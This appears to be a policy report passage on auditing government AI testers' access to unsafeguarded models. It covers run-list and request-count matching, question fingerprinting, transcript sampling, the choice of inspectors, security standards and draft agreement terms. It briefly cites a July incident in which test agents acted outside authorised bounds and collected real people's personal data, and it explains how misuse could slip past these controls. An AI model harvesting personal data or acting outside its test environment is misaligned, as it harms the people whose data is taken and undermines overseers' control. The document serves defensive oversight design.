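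Going to court is slower and less certain, since the June executive order gives developers no rights they can enforce. One possible basis for a claim is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about health and safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the government. The court treated trade secrets as property and found that the government could owe compensation if it had promised confidentiality and then used the data for something else. A signed purpose limit is close to that kind of promise. Nobody seems to have tried this argument for an AI model, and a successful claim would bring money but wouldn't make the agency give up what it had learned.

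The larger problem is that the agency that broke the rule may belong to a government that also buys the developer's products and decides which of them it may export. Since February 2026, American developers have known how much a public quarrel with the defence department can harm them, and some would rather overlook a misused test account than start one. Controls that work without a complaint, such as the second signature at the developer and accounts that close on a fixed date, are therefore more useful than the right to sue.

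## Auditing the access without exposing the tests

A purpose limit does little if nobody can check whether the testing staff keep to it. A developer can check on an ordinary customer by reading their requests, but this works badly with government testers, whose legitimate work consists of dangerous requests and who might not let the developer read them.

### Why reading the requests fails

Very few customers ask how to make a nerve agent, so a developer has good reason to look at an account when a monitor flags such a request. A tester, however, may send many such requests as part of normal testing.

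Suppose the biology test described earlier sends 23,600 requests to a helpful-only model, and 24 of them (about 0.1%) come from a staff member who wants the answers for private use. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous requests will flag about 23,340 legitimate ones along with nearly all of the 24. About 0.1% of the flagged requests will be abuse, the same share as among all requests. A more accurate monitor wouldn't help, because it detects dangerous requests and both kinds are equally dangerous.

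Flags are still useful for subjects outside the test. If the cyber filter stays on during a biology test, its flags will be rare and worth asking the tester about. The developer can set the filter to record only the account and the time. The filter would catch a biology tester who uses the model to hack for another agency, but not one who keeps the model's biology answers.

Testers also have good reason to hide their prompts. The prompts may be classified, and a developer that knows them can train its next model to do well on the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments to prevent a company from watching or influencing its own tests, and cite regulator-run ones for food, medical devices and car emissions.

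The developer can also reasonably complain that it has handed over its most dangerous product and has only the tester's word that the product isn't being misused. Any compromise has to give the developer evidence about misuse without showing it the text of the tests.

### Matching run lists against request counts

The developer's servers can count requests without anyone reading them, and the tester knows how many it meant to send. Comparing the two figures works like this:

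1. Before each run, the tester registers the accounts, the model variant, the start and end times, and a cap on requests. The run file used for two-person approval already contains most of this.
2. When the run ends, the tester's software adds the number of requests it sent, because nobody knows beforehand how many steps an agent will take.
3. The developer's servers record how many requests and tokens each account sent to each model variant in each hour.
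4. Each side sends the other a fingerprint of its figures, and only then the figures themselves. Neither side can adjust its list after seeing the other's.
5. The institute's security team and the developer explain every difference.

Suppose that in one month an institute runs the cyber-range and biology tests worked out earlier, plus a small test of a filter.

| Test | Requests on the run list | Requests the developer counted | Difference |
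| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber range, cyber filter off | 88,500 | 91,300 | 2,800 |
| Biology, helpful-only model | 23,600 | 24,000 | 400 |
| Filter red-team | 7,900 | 8,100 | 200 |
| Total | 120,000 | 123,400 | 3,400 |

Most of the 2,800 extra cyber requests are probably retries. When an answer takes too long, the tester's software sends the request again, and the developer counts two requests where the software logged one. Retries are easy to recognise because each follows within seconds of a failed request of the same length. The 200 extra filter requests may come from the developer's own engineers, who tried the tester's settings before the test.

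The 400 extra requests to the helpful-only model matter more. Suppose 250 of them came from an afternoon when a registered run crashed and a tester restarted it by hand. The other 150 came from one account on a Sunday, when the institute had registered no runs. The account's owner may have been trying out next week's questions, collecting answers to sell, or lending the account to a friend at another agency, or someone may have stolen a session token. The counts can't show which of these happened, but they give the security team a name, a time and a small number of transcripts to read.

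Ignoring differences below some percentage would be a mistake. All 3,400 unexplained requests make up 2.8% of the registered total, so a 3% tolerance would mean ignoring them. Even 150 requests are enough for someone seeking one set of instructions. If the institute can't or won't explain a difference, the developer should assume the worst. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same response when a company refuses an auditor access without adequate justification.

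The comparison involves only numbers, so a program can and should run it every day. An account limited to 100,000 output tokens a minute can produce 144 million in a day and over 4 billion in a month.

Matching finds use of the model outside the registered runs, but it can't find misuse within them. A tester who registers 59 attempts at a task and uses five of them for something else will still produce the right number. The agents in AISI's July incident would probably have passed too, because they misbehaved during authorised runs. A tester can also register more requests than the test needs and use the extras for something else, so whoever approves the run file should check that the test needs that many.

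For tests with fixed questions, the institute can narrow this gap by registering a fingerprint of every question. The developer's server computes the fingerprint of each request, checks it against the list and stores only the fingerprint. Someone could still identify a short question by computing fingerprints for likely guesses, so the tester adds a long random string to each question before fingerprinting it. The server discards the string before passing the question to the model. The institute has to trust the server to follow these steps, unless they run inside a protected program that both sides have inspected. Agents and people testing without a script write their requests as they go, so only the fingerprint of their first request can be registered in advance.

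Counts also reveal details of the tests. A developer could work out from hourly totals and token numbers that a test had 40 tasks with 59 attempts each, and roughly how long the answers were. Daily totals reveal less, but they would also hide an hour of private use on a busy day. For most tests, hourly totals seem worth the information they leak.

Matching counts requires hosted access. If the tester holds the weights, the developer has no counts, and the only figures come from the institute's machines. This is another reason to avoid moving the weights.

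### Reading a random sample

Somebody still has to read some transcripts to find misuse within registered runs. A cleared reviewer who works for neither side could do this and tell the developer only whether each transcript fits its registered run.

The reviewer should choose transcripts from the developer's list of requests instead of from the institute's files, because a dishonest tester would have removed incriminating ones from those files. The institute then has to produce every transcript the reviewer chose. If a request has a stored fingerprint, the reviewer can use it to check that nobody has altered the text.

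The formula for spotting a rare ability also gives the size of the sample. If a share f of all transcripts are abuse, a reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one needs a random sample of n transcripts, where

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

With f at 0.1%, this gives 2,995 transcripts. (Dividing three by f gives a close approximation, 3,000.) The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every case of abuse they read. A reviewer who recognises only half of them needs to read about twice as many transcripts.

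| Share of transcripts that are abuse | Sample if the reviewer recognises all of it | Sample if the reviewer recognises half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | About 300 | About 600 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 6,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |

The formula also assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole, and one month of testing may not produce enough transcripts for that. The example month has 177 long cyber transcripts, 2,360 biology transcripts and 790 filter-test transcripts of ten requests each, or 3,327 in total. If 0.1% of them are abuse, that is about three. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three, the reviewer has to read about 2,100 transcripts, nearly two thirds of the total. That takes 175 hours at five minutes each, and a cyber transcript with 500 requests takes far longer than five minutes.

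A model can read all the transcripts. AISI used both automated scanning and expert reading to review the transcripts of its 122 runs after the July incident. Suppose a scanning model spots each abusive transcript half the time and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would have an 87.5% chance of spotting at least one of the three abusive transcripts, and the reviewer would need about six hours to read the roughly 70 it flagged. Both rates are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured how well a model recognises abuse by a tester. Even so, scanning everything and reading what the model flags seems a much better use of the reviewer's time than reading transcripts at random. The reviewer should also read a few dozen unflagged transcripts to learn what the model misses.

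The reviewer can recognise abuse only by comparing each transcript with its run file. Warning signs include a question outside the registered tasks, the name of a real company or person as a target, or a request to turn an answer into a neat document that the scoring doesn't require. But if a tester asks a registered question and later copies the answer onto a memory stick, the transcript looks normal, so the controls on stored records have to catch the copying.

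A clean sample does not rule out misuse. If a reviewer reads 3,000 of an institute's 40,000 transcripts in a year and finds nothing, up to 40 abusive ones could plausibly remain. A tester who misuses the model once has a 7.5% chance of having that transcript sampled, and one who does it ten times has a 54% chance of having at least one sampled. The review therefore mainly deters repeated misuse.

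### Who could do the inspecting

| Inspector | Could it read the transcripts? | Main strength | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Only if the tester agrees | Knows the model and already holds the counts | Learns the tests, and could use an alleged breach to stop an unwelcome one |
| The institute's own security team | Yes | Can act within minutes | Answers to the same head as the testers |
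| An inspector general or national auditor | Usually, with cleared staff | Has legal powers and can publish | Slow, with few AI specialists |
| A cyber security agency | Yes | Has skilled and cleared staff | May have helped to design the system, or belong to an agency with offensive units |
| A body both sides agree on | If the agreement allows it | Neither side controls it | None seems to exist yet |

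The institute's security team is the natural choice for the daily matching, since speed matters most there and AISI's team caught the July incident, but the security team is poorly placed to judge whether the institute's head misused the access.

Inspectors general are auditors inside US federal departments who report to both Congress and the department's head. The one at the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, can test computer security as well as review documents. In 2022 it reported that its staff had taken control of critical systems at the Census Bureau, another part of the department, in a simulated attack. But presidents can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. In the UK, the National Audit Office examines government departments for Parliament, and the European Court of Auditors audits the European Commission.

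Cyber security agencies have the right skills for an audit but can have conflicts of interest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI repair its network controls, so it would be assessing the results of its own advice. It is also part of GCHQ, so its inspection would do little to reassure a developer worried about its model reaching a sister organisation's offensive unit.

METR is the closest thing to an agreed outside reviewer. In August 2026 AISI announced that it intended to work with METR on an independent review of the July incident, though they had not yet settled its scope. METR has the expertise, but it also has access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models caused the incident. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and audit work, and never accept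 payment that depends on the result. They also consider it risky to let companies choose their own auditors. To choose an auditor for a testing institute, each side could strike names from a shared list and pay half the fee.

It would be sensible for the security team to do the daily matching and the agreed reviewer to handle the sample. Once a year, the national auditor would check that both had done their work, which it could do without reading any transcripts.

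### The security standards that already bind the testers

In the US, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires each agency, including any that tests AI models, to run a security programme and have it independently evaluated every year, normally by the inspector general. The agency rates each system low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach would do, then applies controls from NIST's catalogue. A senior official accepts the remaining risk in writing before anyone uses the system. Separate rules cover classified systems, with the NSA's director as national manager. The director also decides which models count as covered frontier models, so a developer worried about the NSA's interest in its model can't treat those rules as an outside check.

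The UK government launched its scheme, GovAssure, in 2023. A department identifies its critical systems, assesses them against a framework written by the National Cyber Security Centre, and has an independent reviewer check the result. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that reviews of 58 critical systems had found significant gaps, and that several basic controls were at a low level across departments. It isn't clear whether AISI's research platform counts as a critical system, since departments mostly use the term for services the public depends on.

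A 2023 regulation binds EU institutions, including the Commission and therefore the AI Office. It requires each institution to manage its cyber risks under a written framework and to assess its own cyber security maturity at least every two years. An institution must warn CERT-EU, the EU's internal cyber security service, within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, then send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

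These rules mainly protect a government's own information and services. A laptop that only sends requests to a developer's model holds little government information, so an official could reasonably rate it low. That rating would ignore what a thief could do with the model. Before granting access, a developer should ask what rating the tester's system has and whether the person who assigned it knew what the login could reach.

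No audit or certification of the test systems at AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office appears to be public. Unpublished ones may exist, since governments rarely publish security findings about individual systems, but developers and the public can examine only what the testers write about themselves. Hurel and colleagues recommend requiring a security assessment of evaluators before they get access. A government institute could share such an assessment with the developer in confidence.

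### What an agreement should contain

Hurel and colleagues list breach notices, data destruction and termination procedures among the terms that developers and evaluators should agree on. They also want evaluators to report dangerous dual-use capabilities within a fixed number of hours, but don't suggest a number. The wording below is a starting point.

| Subject | Draft term |
| --- | --- |
| Breach notice | Each side tells the other within four hours of suspecting that someone has misused or stolen the access, the model or the test records, or that a model has acted outside the test environment. A written account follows within 72 hours. |
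| Matching and review | The two sides compare counts daily. An agreed reviewer examines the transcripts monthly. |
| Logs | The developer keeps counts and fingerprints for two years. The institute keeps every transcript at least until the reviewer has finished with that month. |
| Suspension | Either side may suspend the access at once, on suspicion alone. It gives written reasons within one working day, and suspended days don't count towards the test period. |
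| Deletion | Within 30 days of the end, each side destroys the other's material, and a named official signs a list of what it destroyed, what it kept and why. |

The notice period should begin when someone suspects a breach, because confirming one can take days. OpenAI heard about AISI's July incident six days after AISI discovered it. Even in four hours, a thief could use up to 24 million tokens at the usual limit, more than twice what Kaunismaa and colleagues needed for their narrow copy of a model's chemistry skills. US agencies have one hour to report incidents to CISA, so a shorter deadline is possible if someone is always on duty. A short deadline will lead to more false alarms, so the agreement should state that a mistaken report has no consequences for whoever made it.

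The developer should also tell the institute about security breaches. The developer may hold the institute's questions, the names of the testing staff and the network addresses they work from, and a thief could use these to write a convincing phishing email. A developer that finds a model attacking outside systems in one test should warn every other institute testing that model.

Keeping the counts for two years makes sense because thefts can stay hidden. The CIA's hacking tools appeared on WikiLeaks almost a year after Joshua Schulte took them. Unlike the transcripts, counts and fingerprints take up very little space and contain no dangerous text.

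A developer could use its right to suspend access to stop a test that was going badly. Adding the lost days to the end of the access period removes some of the benefit. The agreement could also name a mediator to decide within five working days whether access should resume, similar to the independent mediation Brundage and colleagues propose for audit disputes.

Proof of deletion is the weakest term, because nobody can prove that no copy exists. The best available method is to store the material only in encrypted form, with the key in a tamper-resistant device. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, and the device keeps a record of the destruction. Destroying the key does not remove passages that somebody saved unencrypted or wrote down.

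The law may also forbid deletion. American agencies can't destroy federal records except under a schedule approved by the National Archives, and the UK has its own rules for public records. A transcript of a CAISI test may well count as a federal record. A developer should therefore ask, before signing, which schedule applies. Otherwise the institute may promise to delete records that it can't legally destroy.

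### What the published agreements contain

The agreements that matter most are not public. NIST declined to release its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Both companies have since signed updated versions, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. NIST (2026) described its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as flexible enough for a rapid response to new AI advances. That flexibility is useful to testers but makes it harder to guess how firm the security terms are.

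The UK has published memorandums with several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The one with Google, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), runs for 36 months and promises AISI priority technical access to Google DeepMind's frontier models. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and contains nothing about breach notices, logs, suspension or deletion. Its only rules on data concern privacy, including a ban on processing personal data between the parties without a separate agreement. AISI's agents collected the names and email addresses of real people in July. If a Gemini model did the same, the ban might prevent AISI from sending Google the transcripts that explained what had happened.

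In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) published a similar agreement with Anthropic, which provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The two sides describe it as a statement of intent without legal effect, and it has no security terms either. Governments have been more careful in their agreements with each other. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* contains a confidentiality section and doesn't authorise either country to share classified information.

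The memorandum leaves room for binding agreements alongside it, and the detailed security rules for AISI's testing of Google's models are probably in one of those. But while the terms are unpublished, outsiders can't compare what different institutes have accepted, and a new institute can't copy good terms. Publishing them with the technical details blacked out would add little risk, since a term such as a four-hour notice period is no use to an attacker.

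### How much confidence such an audit would give

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) in January 2026 to describe how far people can rely on an audit of a developer. They didn't apply the levels to government testers, so the last column is an adaptation.

| Level | Audit of a developer | Estimated cost | Possible audit of a tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, relying heavily on the company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 | Written answers about accounts, staff and systems |
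| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with samples of logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Run matching, transcript review and interviews |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | A reviewer with live logs who can open any account or transcript |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks meant to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Unannounced visits, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed |

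They consider AAL-1 achievable now and expected AAL-2 to be achievable in 2026, while the two higher levels still need research. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. An audit of one institute's access should cost less than an audit of a whole AI company, but even $1 million would be a tenth of CAISI's reported annual budget. Daily matching is cheap by comparison, because a program does most of it by comparing two lists.

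At AAL-2, an auditor assumes that the organisation isn't actively deceiving anyone. Run matching makes the audit less dependent on this assumption, because the two sets of figures come from organisations with different interests. An institute that wanted to hide a run would have to alter the developer's counts as well as its own. It could still hide misuse inside a registered run, and if its head ordered the misuse, the staff who prepare transcripts for the reviewer might be under the same orders. Detecting that would take something closer to AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues compare with the verification of arms control treaties, but few governments would accept unannounced visits on behalf of a private company.

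Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change. Under such a rule, AISI's decision to allow open internet access would have lapsed when more capable models arrived. An approval of a test environment should therefore list the model, the disabled safeguards and the network connections, and it should expire when any of these changes.
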